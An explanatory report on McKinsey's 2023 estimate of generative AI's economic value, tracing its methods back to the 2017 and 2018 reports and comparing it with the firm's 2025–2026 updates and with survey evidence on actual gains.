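# McKinsey's 2023 estimate of the economic potential of generative AI

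## What McKinsey published in 2023 and the earlier reports it built on

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, estimates the economic value of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images or other content, usually with large models trained on broad data. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about half a year earlier, and companies were trying to work out what the technology was worth to them. McKinsey estimated that it could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide, and compared this with the British economy, which produced $3.1 trillion in 2021. The report's other well-known estimate is that existing technologies together could automate activities that take 60 to 70 percent of employees' time.

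Both figures are estimates of what would follow if organisations applied the technology wherever McKinsey judged it could work. McKinsey had been making such estimates since 2017, and the 2023 numbers are partly updates of older ones.

### Authorship and commercial interest

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, produced the report with the firm's consulting practices. McKinsey's partners fund the institute. The report's outside advisers included Martin Neil Baily, an economist at the Brookings Institution who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI at work.

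McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains when executives believe that a lot of money is at stake. Its research and consulting are closely linked. *Crossing the frontier*, McKinsey's collection of guidance for companies on applying AI, opens with the value estimate from the institute's 2018 paper and calls it "an enormous opportunity". McKinsey took the examples behind that estimate partly from thousands of projects that its analytics consultants had carried out for clients.

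Those projects are an advantage, because few academic economists get to see what a piece of software saved a particular insurer or retailer. But companies that hire consultants for an analytics project are not a random sample, and outsiders cannot check confidential client work. McKinsey also added what it called "more theoretical applications", where it assumed that a use in one sector would carry over to another. These problems don't make the estimates wrong, but they are a reason to examine the assumptions closely, especially those that raise the totals.

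### The basic concepts

McKinsey used two methods to estimate the value of generative AI. One method examines use cases, each of which applies generative AI to one business problem and has a measurable result. McKinsey's example is writing personalised marketing emails, where the result might be a lower cost per email, or higher sales because the emails are better. McKinsey identified 63 use cases in 16 business functions, such as marketing, customer service and software engineering. It estimated savings relative to functional spending, which is the amount companies spend on a given function.

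The other method starts from workers. McKinsey used O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by what people in them do, to divide the work of about 850 occupations into about 2,100 activities. For example, the activities of a university teacher of English language and literature include preparing tests, evaluating students' work, guiding class discussions and tutoring students who need extra help.

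Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a teacher works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on tests and marking. If existing software could do both jobs well enough, the teacher's technical automation potential is 12 hours out of 40, or 30 percent. Technical automation potential is the share of working time that existing technology could in theory take over, regardless of cost or whether anyone uses it that way. Now suppose the university hands four of those hours, all marking, over to software. Automation adoption, the share of working time that machines have taken over by a given date, is then 10 percent.

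Before adoption can catch up with potential, someone has to turn a laboratory capability into a product that fits the task. The product has to cost less than the teacher's time, which will happen sooner in countries with higher wages, and universities have to buy it. McKinsey was unsure how long all this would take, so it ran its model with every assumption set for fast automation (the early scenario) and again with every assumption set for slow automation (the late scenario). The midpoint scenario lies halfway between them.

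Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per full-time worker. The four hours saved on marking raise it only if they lead to a change such as the teacher tutoring more students, or the university teaching the same number of students with fewer paid hours. Economists often prefer total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. A university that bought very expensive software to save those four hours could show a large gain in labour productivity and almost none in total factor productivity.

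Adding up savings one employer at a time leaves out what economists call general equilibrium effects, which are knock-on changes in wages, prices, employment and demand. If every university automated its marking at once, for example, the demand for teachers would change, and so would their pay, the price of a degree and perhaps the number of people who wanted one.

### The headline numbers

The five figures that readers most often take from the 2023 report measure different things, and they do not all concern the same technology.

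| Figure | What it measures | Technology | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Value of the 63 use cases if organisations applied them across industries; no date | Generative AI | Use cases |
| $6.1–7.9 trillion a year | The same value plus productivity gains in other knowledge work, minus the overlap; no date | Generative AI | Both |
| 60–70% of working time | Technical automation potential in 2023 | All existing technology, including generative AI | Work activities |
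| Half of working time, between 2030 and 2060 | When automation adoption reaches 50% of the time people spent on 2023 activities; midpoint 2045 | All automation technology | Work activities |
| 0.1–0.6 percentage points a year | Addition to labour productivity growth through 2040 | Generative AI | Work activities |

The 60 to 70 percent figure covers generative AI combined with every earlier technology, from industrial robots to ordinary data-processing software. McKinsey's comparable figure before generative AI was already about 50 percent. McKinsey estimated the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion separately, from the use cases, so multiplying hours by wages does not convert one figure into the other.

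The figure of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion combines the two methods. To the use-case total, McKinsey added the productivity gains that generative AI might bring across knowledge workers' activities, including through its addition to software that people already use. The use cases already included some of those gains, since a marketing email costs less largely because someone spent less time writing it, so McKinsey subtracted the overlap. This left $3.5 trillion to add to both ends of the use-case range. Because McKinsey treated that amount as fixed, all the uncertainty shown in the larger range comes from the use cases.

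McKinsey did not tie either dollar figure to a particular year. It did date its adoption estimate, which said employers might automate half of working time as early as 2030 or as late as 2060. This is consistent with its claim that technology could already take over well over half of working time, because that claim concerns technical potential rather than adoption. A reader who confuses the two will expect automation that McKinsey did not predict.

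McKinsey also estimated that automation of all kinds, including generative AI, could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. This broader estimate is the one to compare with the McKinsey Global Institute's earlier work on automation, which made no separate estimate for generative AI.

### The two reports of 2017

The activity method comes from *A future that works*, which the McKinsey Global Institute published in January 2017. The institute judged which work activities could be automated and added up the time people spend on them, whereas the best-known earlier estimates had classified whole occupations as at risk or not. It concluded that technology already demonstrated by then could automate activities that took up about half of the world's working time. Workers earned almost $16 trillion a year in wages for those activities.

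That sum is what employers paid in wages for the work, so it is not directly comparable to the later estimates in the trillions. It does not subtract the cost of the machines that would take over the work or account for what the workers would do next.

Because the institute counted activities rather than jobs, its conclusion about occupations was milder than the headline might suggest. Fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of activities that technology could automate. Most were mixed, like the English teacher's, where software might do the marking while a person still led the seminar. The institute estimated that automation could raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year, assuming that displaced workers found other work.

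Much depends on that assumption. In late 2017 the institute examined it in *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, estimating how many people would have to change jobs by 2030 and assessing whether there would be work for them. Automation might displace anywhere from almost none to 30 percent of the world's working hours by then, with a midpoint of 15 percent. The midpoint meant about 400 million workers displaced, and the fastest scenario about 800 million. Between 75 million and 375 million of them might have to switch occupational categories and learn new skills.

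The institute estimated that rising incomes, ageing populations, investment in infrastructure and energy, and new technology would create demand for 555 million to 890 million additional jobs by 2030, enough to offset those losses. The upper part of that range depends on governments and companies spending more on things such as construction and care than they were on course to spend. Even if job gains match losses worldwide, some towns and some workers, such as a fifty-year-old clerk, could still do badly.

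For the 2023 report, McKinsey kept the activity method but changed its judgement of what machines can do. Its estimate of the share of working time that could be automated rose from half to 60–70 percent, mainly because generative AI had enabled software to handle ordinary language sooner than expected. The estimate rose most for expert and managerial work, which the 2017 study had rated as hard to automate. For managing and developing people, for example, it rose from 16 percent to 49 percent.

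### The use-case paper of 2018

The 2023 report's estimates of monetary value built on a separate paper, *Notes from the AI frontier*, which McKinsey Global Institute published in April 2018. This discussion paper collected more than 400 use cases from 19 industries and nine business functions. It covered both traditional analytics and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A typical use case links a technique to a business result. For example, retailers with physical shops might raise sales by 1 to 2 percent by using customer data to tailor offers to individuals every day.

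The institute added such effects together and estimated a total of $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion a year. It warned that the figures were "not forecasts for a particular period", and that its collection of use cases was incomplete and might overstate or understate the potential of some sectors. At the time, only about a fifth of the companies that knew about AI were using it in a core business process or at scale.

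The paper also describes what held deep learning back at the time. Most systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. The institute cited an estimate that a system needed around 5,000 labelled examples per category to perform acceptably and at least 10 million to match a human. Models trained for one use also performed badly in others, so a company often had to train a new one even for a similar problem. Both limits apply much less to the large general models behind generative AI, which handle many tasks and learn from large quantities of text and images without that kind of labelling. This is a fair reason for McKinsey to have estimated their value separately. The 2018 total left out generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for producing realistic images and text, because hardly any businesses were using them yet.

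In 2023 McKinsey described its earlier total as a 2017 estimate of what "AI could deliver". The 2018 paper had credited that total, $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion, to all analytical techniques together. It used "AI" to mean only deep learning, which accounted for $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion, or about 40 percent. The 2023 estimate for generative AI, $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion, is a modest supplement to the full total but about three-quarters of what the institute had expected from deep learning.

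McKinsey's comparison uses the wide definition. By 2023 it had raised its estimate of the value of non-generative AI and analytics to between $11 trillion and $17.7 trillion, and it wrote that generative AI would add 15 to 40 percent. The 15 percent comes from dividing the lowest figure for generative AI by the highest for the older techniques, and the 40 percent from dividing the highest by the lowest. Dividing low by low and high by high gives 24 and 25 percent, a much narrower range with a lower maximum.

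The parts of a company expected to produce the most value also changed. In 2018 the largest sums were in marketing and sales, supply-chain management and manufacturing, where the software was used mostly for prediction: when a machine will fail, how much stock to hold, which route a lorry should take. Generative AI does little of that, and McKinsey's 2023 estimates for manufacturing and supply chains are much lower. Marketing and sales stayed near the top. Together with customer operations, software engineering, and research and development, it accounts for about 75 percent of the value McKinsey found in the 63 use cases.

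## How the $2.6–4.4 trillion figure was calculated

McKinsey estimated how much money each use case could save and added up the savings. It started from its own database of AI applications, work that goes back to the roughly 400 use cases the McKinsey Global Institute collected in 2018, and consulted more than 100 specialists in industries and functions. It kept only applications where generative AI would do significantly better than older technology. For example, it included software that answers customers' questions, because the value comes from handling language, but excluded software that plans delivery routes, because the value comes from numerical calculation even if a planner can talk to the software in plain English. This left 63 use cases in 16 functions.

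### From industry revenue to savings

For each industry, McKinsey multiplied 2022 revenue by the share that companies spend on a given function. It then estimated how much of that spending the use cases would affect and what percentage gain they would bring. The percentages came from experts, McKinsey's experiments and published studies. Finally, McKinsey added up the results across functions and industries.

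For example, a hypothetical industry with revenue of $1 trillion might spend 4 percent of it, or $40 billion, on customer service. If the use cases affect three-quarters of that spending and make it 40 percent more productive, the value is $12 billion a year, or 30 percent of the industry's customer service spending.

Because the method multiplies several estimates, modest errors in the same direction compound. If the cost share, the affected share and the percentage gain were each 20 percent too high, the result would be 73 percent too high. By comparison, the top of McKinsey's published range is 69 percent above the bottom.

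Some use cases raise sales instead of cutting costs, and McKinsey converted these into savings too. For example, if generative AI made a retailer's $100 million annual marketing budget 10 percent more effective, McKinsey would count about $10 million, the extra amount the retailer would otherwise have had to spend to get the same result. It would not count the extra sales. This is sensible for a worldwide total, because a retailer that sells more through better advertising takes many of those sales from competitors, and adding up everyone's extra revenue would include sales that had only moved from one retailer to another.

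### Two functions worked through

McKinsey estimated that generative AI could save companies 30 to 45 percent of their spending on customer operations, or $340 billion to $470 billion a year. It did not state the total spending behind this estimate, but dividing the savings by the percentages gives roughly $1.13 trillion at the low end and $1.04 trillion at the high end. For software engineering, McKinsey estimated a gain of 20 to 45 percent, worth $580 billion to $1.2 trillion. The same calculation gives spending of roughly $2.9 trillion at the low end and $2.7 trillion at the high end.

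In both functions, the low and high ends of the range imply nearly the same spending, and rounding could explain the difference. McKinsey therefore seems to have used a single spending figure for each function and varied only the percentage gain. If so, the published range does not account for error in the spending figures.

The software engineering spending base of $2.8 trillion would have been nearly 3 percent of the world economy in 2022, enough to employ 28 million engineers at $100,000 each. The world's developer workforce was commonly estimated at about that size at the time, and many of those developers worked in countries where pay is much lower. The base looks high unless it also includes substantial spending on contractors, tools and overheads.

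The percentage gains are also much larger than those found in the experiments McKinsey cited. For customer service, it relied partly on a study of a company with about 5,000 support agents, in which agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour, spending about 12 percent less time on each. To save 30 to 45 percent, companies would also need far fewer customers to reach a human. McKinsey assumed this, estimating that generative AI could cut the contacts people handle by up to half. If agents' time were the only cost, the number of issues they handle would have to fall by about 20 to 37 percent, in addition to the 12 percent saving on each issue. Chatbots might well achieve that, but the study did not test it, because it measured people working with an assistant.

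For software, McKinsey cited an experiment in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a task 56 percent faster. The task was to write a small, self-contained program, but engineers also spend much of their week in meetings, testing and working out what to build. If AI cut the time for affected work by 56 percent, that work would have to account for 36 percent of software engineering spending to reach McKinsey's lower figure and 80 percent to reach the upper one. The lower figure was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023. The upper one required tools that could do most of the job. Copilot could not do that then, though coding agents now come much closer.

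Contact-centre work and coding may also be unusually easy cases. In the Fortune article *McKinsey senior partner*, David Pralong (2026), a partner at the firm, pointed out that companies had standardised both before AI, for unrelated reasons. McKinsey's total covers 16 functions, and success in these two is weak evidence about functions where every team works in its own way.

### The larger totals

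McKinsey added a flat $3.5 trillion for other knowledge work to both ends of the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion use-case estimate, for a total of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. This makes the total look more precise than the use-case estimate, because its top is 30 percent above its bottom rather than 69 percent. The added component, however, covers a much wider and less well-defined set of tasks.

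McKinsey then added the value of older kinds of AI and analytics, $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion, to get $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion for AI of all kinds. McKinsey's "15 to 40 percent" comes from dividing the low end of the generative AI range by the high end of the range for older AI, and the high end by the low end. Applied to the larger generative AI total, this method gives an increase of 34 to 72 percent, a wider range than the 45 to 55 percent found by dividing low by low and high by high.

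The grand total equals roughly a fifth of the world economy in 2022, and some readers mistook it for the size of the AI market. Tech.co's *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts* reported that the global AI market could soon bring in that much a year. Market size is what customers pay suppliers, but McKinsey was estimating what customers might gain. The two can differ widely, since a company can save a million dollars with software that costs a thousand.

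### Why the figure is not a forecast of GDP

The use-case total is for a hypothetical economy with the same industries and spending as in 2022, but where every organisation that could use the 63 applications already does. McKinsey left out new products and services, so the true value could be higher. The net value is lower than the total because McKinsey also left out the cost of implementing the technology.

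McKinsey gave no date for reaching this state. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Where AI's productivity revolution will strike first* (2023) that the pace would depend on how many companies adopted the use cases and how fast, and that it would "undoubtedly take years". When the World Economic Forum republished the findings, it dated the figure to 2040. The most likely explanation is that it confused the figure with McKinsey's separate productivity forecast, which runs to that year.

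The more common mistake is to treat the savings as growth in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), a Fortune article published the same day as the report, dropped the lower end of the range and presented the upper end as an addition to the world economy. McKinsey encouraged this reading by comparing the figure with Britain's GDP. Its 2023 report said generative AI could add "the equivalent of" this sum, but its later *Beyond the hype*, a collection of its articles for technology and media companies, says without that qualifier that the technology "could add to the economy" $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

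If an insurer saves $10 million a year by running a smaller call centre, and the agents who leave find equally productive work elsewhere, the economy produces about $10 million more. If they stay unemployed, the economy produces no more than before, even though the insurer is $10 million better off. McKinsey's total is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show who benefits. Axios reported McKinsey's estimate that banks could gain up to $340 billion a year, equal to 9 to 15 percent of their profits, but if every bank cut its costs, banks would pass part of that money on to customers as they competed.

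Treating the figure as GDP also leads to odd comparisons. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* compared the $4.4 trillion with economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.5 percent productivity gain over ten years, and called the difference hundredfold. McKinsey's figure is in dollars a year with no date, while Acemoglu's is a percentage over a decade. A crude conversion gives a roughly ninefold difference, since 0.5 percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion is $500 billion.

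Nobody outside McKinsey can rerun the calculation, because the firm has not published the database or the cost shares for each industry. Outsiders can calculate some ratios from the published numbers, as with customer operations, but they cannot find out what McKinsey assumed about, say, an airline's spending on customer service. McKinsey says its numbers are directional rather than precise. That is a fair defence when a company is deciding whether to look at customer service before manufacturing, but a weaker one for a worldwide total that McKinsey puts at the front of its reports.

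### The 2026 estimate, after costs

McKinsey's *The AI value curve*, published on 14 October 2026, does subtract the cost of using AI, and estimates the value at $2.52 trillion a year. Its listing in McKinsey's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* gives its purpose as finding where companies can use AI most cost-effectively.

McKinsey looked at tasks within 831 occupations, broken down by region and industry. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), McKinsey compared the hourly cost of a person doing each task, including benefits and overheads, with the cost of running the AI and having people check and redo its work. It multiplied the difference, which is the gain per hour, by the hours that generative AI could take on, and added up only the tasks where AI was cheaper.

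The results depend heavily on wages. The most detailed account, ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026), gives approximate values read from McKinsey's charts. Worldwide, the gain from an hour of AI work averages about $20 for a chief executive's tasks, $15 for a lawyer's, $6 for a software developer's and $1.50 for a customer service agent's. It is negative for waiters and assembly workers. McKinsey assumed that AI models cost the same everywhere, so the gain is larger where wages are higher. For a software developer's tasks in the United States, it is more than $30 an hour.

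In the 2023 method, the value of generative AI in customer operations was 30 to 45 percent of what companies spent on them, so it was always positive, whether a call centre was cheap or expensive to run. In the 2026 analysis, customer service is among the jobs with the most hours that AI could take on, but each hour is worth little, and automating some sales and office work may not save any money where wages are low.

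Checking is a large part of the cost of using an AI agent. ZDNet Korea describes a rule of thumb that McKinsey included in its analysis, from David Tepper, the chief executive of Ascerta. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and checking an AI agent's attempt takes 10. A successful attempt saves the person 50 minutes, while a failed one wastes 10 because the person still has to do the job. The agent is therefore worth using when its chance of success is greater than 10 divided by 60, or about 17 percent. The rule leaves out the price of the AI and assumes that the checker catches every failure.

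McKinsey also tested what would happen if AI cost 30 percent more. The worldwide value fell by $850 billion, to $1.67 trillion. IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) gives a proportionally similar drop for the United States, from $960 billion to $640 billion. The price increase was hypothetical, but ZDNet Korea notes that actual AI prices have recently moved by more than 30 percent.

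If a 30 percent increase in the cost of running and checking the AI removes $850 billion of value, the original cost must have been at least $2.8 trillion. It was probably higher, because companies would limit their losses by stopping using AI for tasks where it no longer saved money. Adding the $2.52 trillion of value puts the cost of having people do the same work at $5.3 trillion or more. By McKinsey's numbers, running and checking the AI would therefore cost more than half as much as the labour it replaces.

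The calculations behind the $2.52 trillion figure and the earlier figure of as much as $4.4 trillion cover different things, so the difference does not show that McKinsey has lowered its estimate.

| | June 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | 63 use cases | Tasks in 831 occupations |
| Starting point | Functional spending in 2022 | Hourly labour costs |
| More effective marketing and sales | Counted as savings | Counted only where AI saves labour |
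| Running and checking the AI | Not subtracted | Subtracted |
| Set-up costs, such as training and new systems | Not subtracted | Not subtracted |
| Value per year | $2.6–4.4 trillion | $2.52 trillion |

The newer estimate uses occupations and hours, so it is closer to the work-activity method behind the extra $3.5 trillion than to the use cases. It also covers only existing ways of working, which helps explain why its US figure of $960 billion is so far below the McKinsey Global Institute's November 2025 US estimate of $2.9 trillion. The institute's figure is for 2030, includes robots, and assumes that organisations redesign whole workflows.

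### What companies report so far

McKinsey's yearly survey offers some evidence on how much of this value companies have turned into profit. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of that profit and called its effect significant.

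The share of respondents reporting any effect on profit has hardly changed. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that it was 39 percent in the 2025 survey, and that most of those respondents put the effect at under 5 percent of profit.

The survey answers about individual functions are closer to the 2023 method. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations, 38 percent said it had cut costs there over the past year, but most of them put the cut at 10 percent or less. No more than 7 percent of respondents in any function reported a cut of 20 percent or more, while McKinsey's estimate of potential savings in customer operations starts at 30 percent. The comparison is rough because the survey covers a single year and only 44 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, whereas the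 2023 estimate assumes full adoption. Still, very few companies have come near savings that large, even in functions where they already use AI.

Other surveys have found similar results. A review from Harvard's Belfer Center cites a January 2026 Deloitte study in which 40 percent of respondents reported cost savings and 20 percent reported higher revenue. The review also notes that these surveys, including McKinsey's, cover AI in general, so some of the reported gains come from older techniques and generative AI's share is presumably smaller.

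Individual workers are much more positive. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But people may overrate their own improvement, and saved time, like the teacher's hours of marking, is worth money to an employer only if it is put to good use. According to ZDNet Korea, McKinsey warned in a 2026 analysis that such gains can disappear into unmeasured slack when companies have no plan for the freed time. The 2023 calculation counted the full productivity gain as a saving.

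## How McKinsey estimated automatable work time and the dates of adoption

McKinsey estimated the share of working time that technology could take over by comparing what each work activity requires with what machines can do. The estimate covered 47 countries with about 80 percent of the world's workforce. McKinsey split each of 850 occupations into 20 or 30 activities, many of which are shared between occupations, so the total is only about 2,100.

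### Scoring the activities

McKinsey listed 18 capabilities that work can require, among them understanding language, logical reasoning, creativity, sensing other people's emotions and fine motor skills. It rated the level of each capability that each activity requires, on a four-step scale from no requirement to the performance of the top quarter of people. McKinsey assigned these nearly 38,000 scores by matching keywords in the activity descriptions to capabilities, and people then checked the results.

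Experts estimated the earliest and latest dates at which machines would reach each level. An activity counts as automatable once machines meet all its requirements. If $h_a$ is the time people spend on activity $a$, $r_{ak}$ the level of capability $k$ it requires, and $m_k(t)$ the level machines have reached by year $t$, the technical automation potential is

$$P(t)=\frac{\sum_a h_a\,\mathbf{1}[m_k(t)\ge r_{ak}\ \text{for every } k]}{\sum_a h_a}$$

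The bracket equals 1 if machines meet every requirement and 0 if they miss even one. Suppose the only abilities machines lack for marking essays are an average person's reading and reasoning. When machines have both, all the hours of marking become automatable at once. Guiding a class discussion might also require a good sense of how students are feeling. Its bracket would then stay at 0, even if software could already prepare the questions.

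The estimate of automatable work time can jump when experts change the date for a single capability. In 2017, they expected machines to understand language as well as an average person in 2027 at the earliest, but in 2023 they moved that date to 2023. Activities that need this capability take up about a quarter of all working time.

### What generative AI added

McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* describes a chart from the 2023 report that compares technical potential with and without generative AI. The figures without generative AI come from McKinsey's earlier assessment. All the figures are midpoints between the experts' early and late estimates.

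| Activity | Without generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| Managing and developing people | 15.5% | 49% |
| Dealing with customers and other stakeholders | 24% | 45% |
| Processing data | 73% | 90.5% |
| Collecting data | 68% | 79% |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 45% | 46% |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 72.5% | 73% |
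| All activities | 51% | 63% |

Generative AI therefore adds about 12 percentage points to the share of work time that could be automated, and older technology accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total. The 12 points exclude work that older software could already handle, some of which generative AI may do better. The two estimates also come from rounds of expert judgement several years apart, so part of the increase may reflect progress in other technologies.

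McKinsey's estimate of how much physical work could be automated barely changed, because language ability was rarely the obstacle. To automate plumbing, for example, a machine must be able to use a wrench behind a sink.

### A different test of the same activities

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, also used O*NET but considered only language models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model classified the tasks.

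About 15 percent of US work tasks passed with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent passed with additional software built around it. This meant that about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent could see at least half affected.

The two studies measure different things, although the upper figure is close to McKinsey's. When a task takes half as long, a person still has to do the other half. If all tasks were equally long and every exposed task took exactly half the time, workers would save 24 to 28 percent of their working time. McKinsey's test is stricter because a machine must be able to do the whole activity, but McKinsey also considers a much wider range of technology.

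The jump from 15 percent to about half is relevant to the timing of adoption because most of the exposure that Eloundou and colleagues found depended on software that somebody still had to build.

### How tasks fit together

Both studies score tasks separately and add them up, which leaves out how tasks in a job depend on each other and the new work that automating one can create. A teacher who marks 30 essays learns which students have misunderstood the book, and uses that in the next class. If software does the marking, she has to get the information some other way. Someone also has to give the software the right instructions and answer the student who disputes a grade.

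In the McKinsey Global Institute report *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) note that employment of radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, despite rapid progress in AI that reads scans. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models. These figures are better evidence about jobs than about time saved, since software could be reducing the time each scan takes while doctors order more scans.

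The sum of the activity scores could also be too low. A company that redesigns a process may find that some activities are unnecessary, such as a weekly report that only tells one department what another is doing. AI agents that carry out a long series of steps also need fewer handovers to people. The sum is therefore neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum. Yee and colleagues accept much of this criticism, writing that applying AI to individual tasks within old processes is unlikely to deliver the gains now possible.

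### From technical potential to adoption

McKinsey dated adoption by passing each activity through four stages.

The first stage is technical feasibility, and its timing comes from the dates the experts gave. In the second stage, developers turn the capability into a product that works in a real workplace. For example, software that can mark an essay in a laboratory still needs to handle a school's grading rules and connect to its records.

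The third stage lasts until the product costs no more than the worker. McKinsey worked this out for each activity and country. Suppose the highest wage is $100 an hour, software starts at 20 percent of that, or $20, and its cost falls by 5.3 percent a year. A worker earning a constant $10 an hour stays cheaper until

$$20\times(1-0.053)^t=10$$

which gives $t=\ln 0.5/\ln 0.947$, or about 13 years. If the wage rises by 2 percent a year, the wait is about nine years. If the worker already earns $20, there is no wait at all.

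A decline of 5.3 percent a year looks slow for generative AI, because the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen much faster since 2023. But the software is only part of the cost. McKinsey's October 2026 value estimate also includes the cost of the time people spend checking AI's work, which rises with wages.

In the last stage, use spreads from the first employers to the rest. McKinsey modelled this with a Bass diffusion curve, a standard tool for describing how new products spread:

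$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, $p$ is the tendency to adopt independently, and $q$ is the tendency to copy others. Growth is slow while there are few users to copy, then speeds up, and slows again when few potential users are left. Based on earlier technologies, McKinsey assumed that adoption would take between 8 and 27 years to reach a plateau.

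For example, if $p=0.03$ and $q=0.38$ (values often used for consumer products, not McKinsey's), the curve reaches 4 percent adoption after one year, 33 percent after five, 50 percent after about six and a half, and 81 percent after ten.

An imaginary activity shows how the stages combine. Machines can do it in 2023, and developers need two years to make a product. With the 13-year wait for costs and this diffusion curve, half the employers would be using it by about 2044. Where the worker already earns $20 an hour, half would be using it by about 2031, and the difference is due only to wages.

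### The resulting dates

McKinsey estimated that half of working time across all activities would be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Its previous range was 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint of 2053. Its original 2017 estimate was 2055, give or take up to 20 years, according to *Harnessing Automation for a Future That Works*, a McKinsey article reprinted by Robotics 24/7.

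The midpoint, 2045, is the average of the early and late dates and not necessarily the most likely year. McKinsey did not attach probabilities to its scenarios. Because the range spans 30 years, it is hard to say what evidence before 2030 would show it to be wrong.

### The November 2025 update

Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US working hours. Software "agents" could do 44 percent and "robots" 13 percent. They used both words broadly, so an agent can be any machine that does nonphysical work, including software without AI.

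The 57 percent figure is lower than the earlier 60 to 70 percent, despite two years of rapid progress, mostly because the two figures cover different scenarios and regions. According to the notes, 57 percent is the experts' late scenario for the United States, and the early scenario is 65 percent. The notes describe 60 to 70 percent as the early scenario for the whole world, though the 2023 headline did not label it that way. The US midpoint would be 61 percent, close to the 2023 global midpoint of 63 percent.

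The companion report on Europe, *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026), also uses the late scenario and puts the automation potential in ten European countries at 58 percent.

Yee and colleagues also estimated that automation could produce $2.9 trillion a year in economic value in the United States by 2030. This figure is based on projected adoption rather than technical potential. In the midpoint scenario, machines take over 27 percent of current work hours, with sector shares ranging from 20 percent in healthcare to 31 percent in manufacturing. The $2.9 trillion is what employers now pay people for those hours, which implies a total wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. The estimate excludes the cost of buying and running the machines and the value of whatever people do with the time they save.

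Generative AI accounts for $1.4 trillion of the total, and capabilities that existed earlier for the remaining $1.5 trillion. The report stresses redesigning whole workflows, which companies would have to do to realise the value, but redesign is not part of the calculation. The calculation multiplies adoption by employment and wages in each occupation, then divides the result among business functions.

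The report also estimates $6.4 trillion for the United States and $28.7 trillion for the world, without any allowance for adoption. The world figure is up from an earlier "about $26 trillion", which seems to be the $25.6 trillion at the top of McKinsey's 2023 range for all AI. McKinsey based that earlier figure largely on use cases rather than wages, so the increase is a poor measure of how far the technology has advanced.

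The 27 percent is close to McKinsey's previous forecast, the midpoint scenario in *A new future of work* (2024), which had up to 30 percent of hours automated by 2030. That pace would still be fast, because employers would be using nearly half of the late-scenario potential within about five years of the report. Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023, although cloud computing had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

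### The September 2026 report on jobs

The McKinsey Global Institute's next major US report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimated changes in labour demand, meaning the number of full-time workers employers need, instead of hours. It estimated that automation could reduce demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of employees, might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how quickly employers automate and how far that reduces their need for workers.

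Estrada (2026) reported in the Fortune article *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035* that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and about 80 percent of hours in office and administrative support.

The two sets of figures can be reconciled. If 11 million is 7 percent of employees, there are about 157 million employees, and 36 million jobs is 23 percent of that total. Half of all hours would equal about 79 million jobs. An hour of automated work would then reduce labour demand by less than half an hour, which fits Ramírez and colleagues' statement that automation does not cause job losses one for one. For example, an accountant whose software prepares the accounts may spend the afternoon advising clients.

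The meaning of "could automate" in the press figure is less clear. If it refers to technical potential, the claim is not new, because McKinsey already put that above half in 2025. If it refers to adoption, the share would have to roughly double between 2030 and 2035, and the United States would reach the halfway mark ten years before the global midpoint. That is possible in a country with high wages and falls near the fast end of the 2023 range. The 36 million figure does not show which meaning is intended. If each automated hour reduces demand for labor by at most one hour, that figure requires only that machines take over at least 23 percent of hours.

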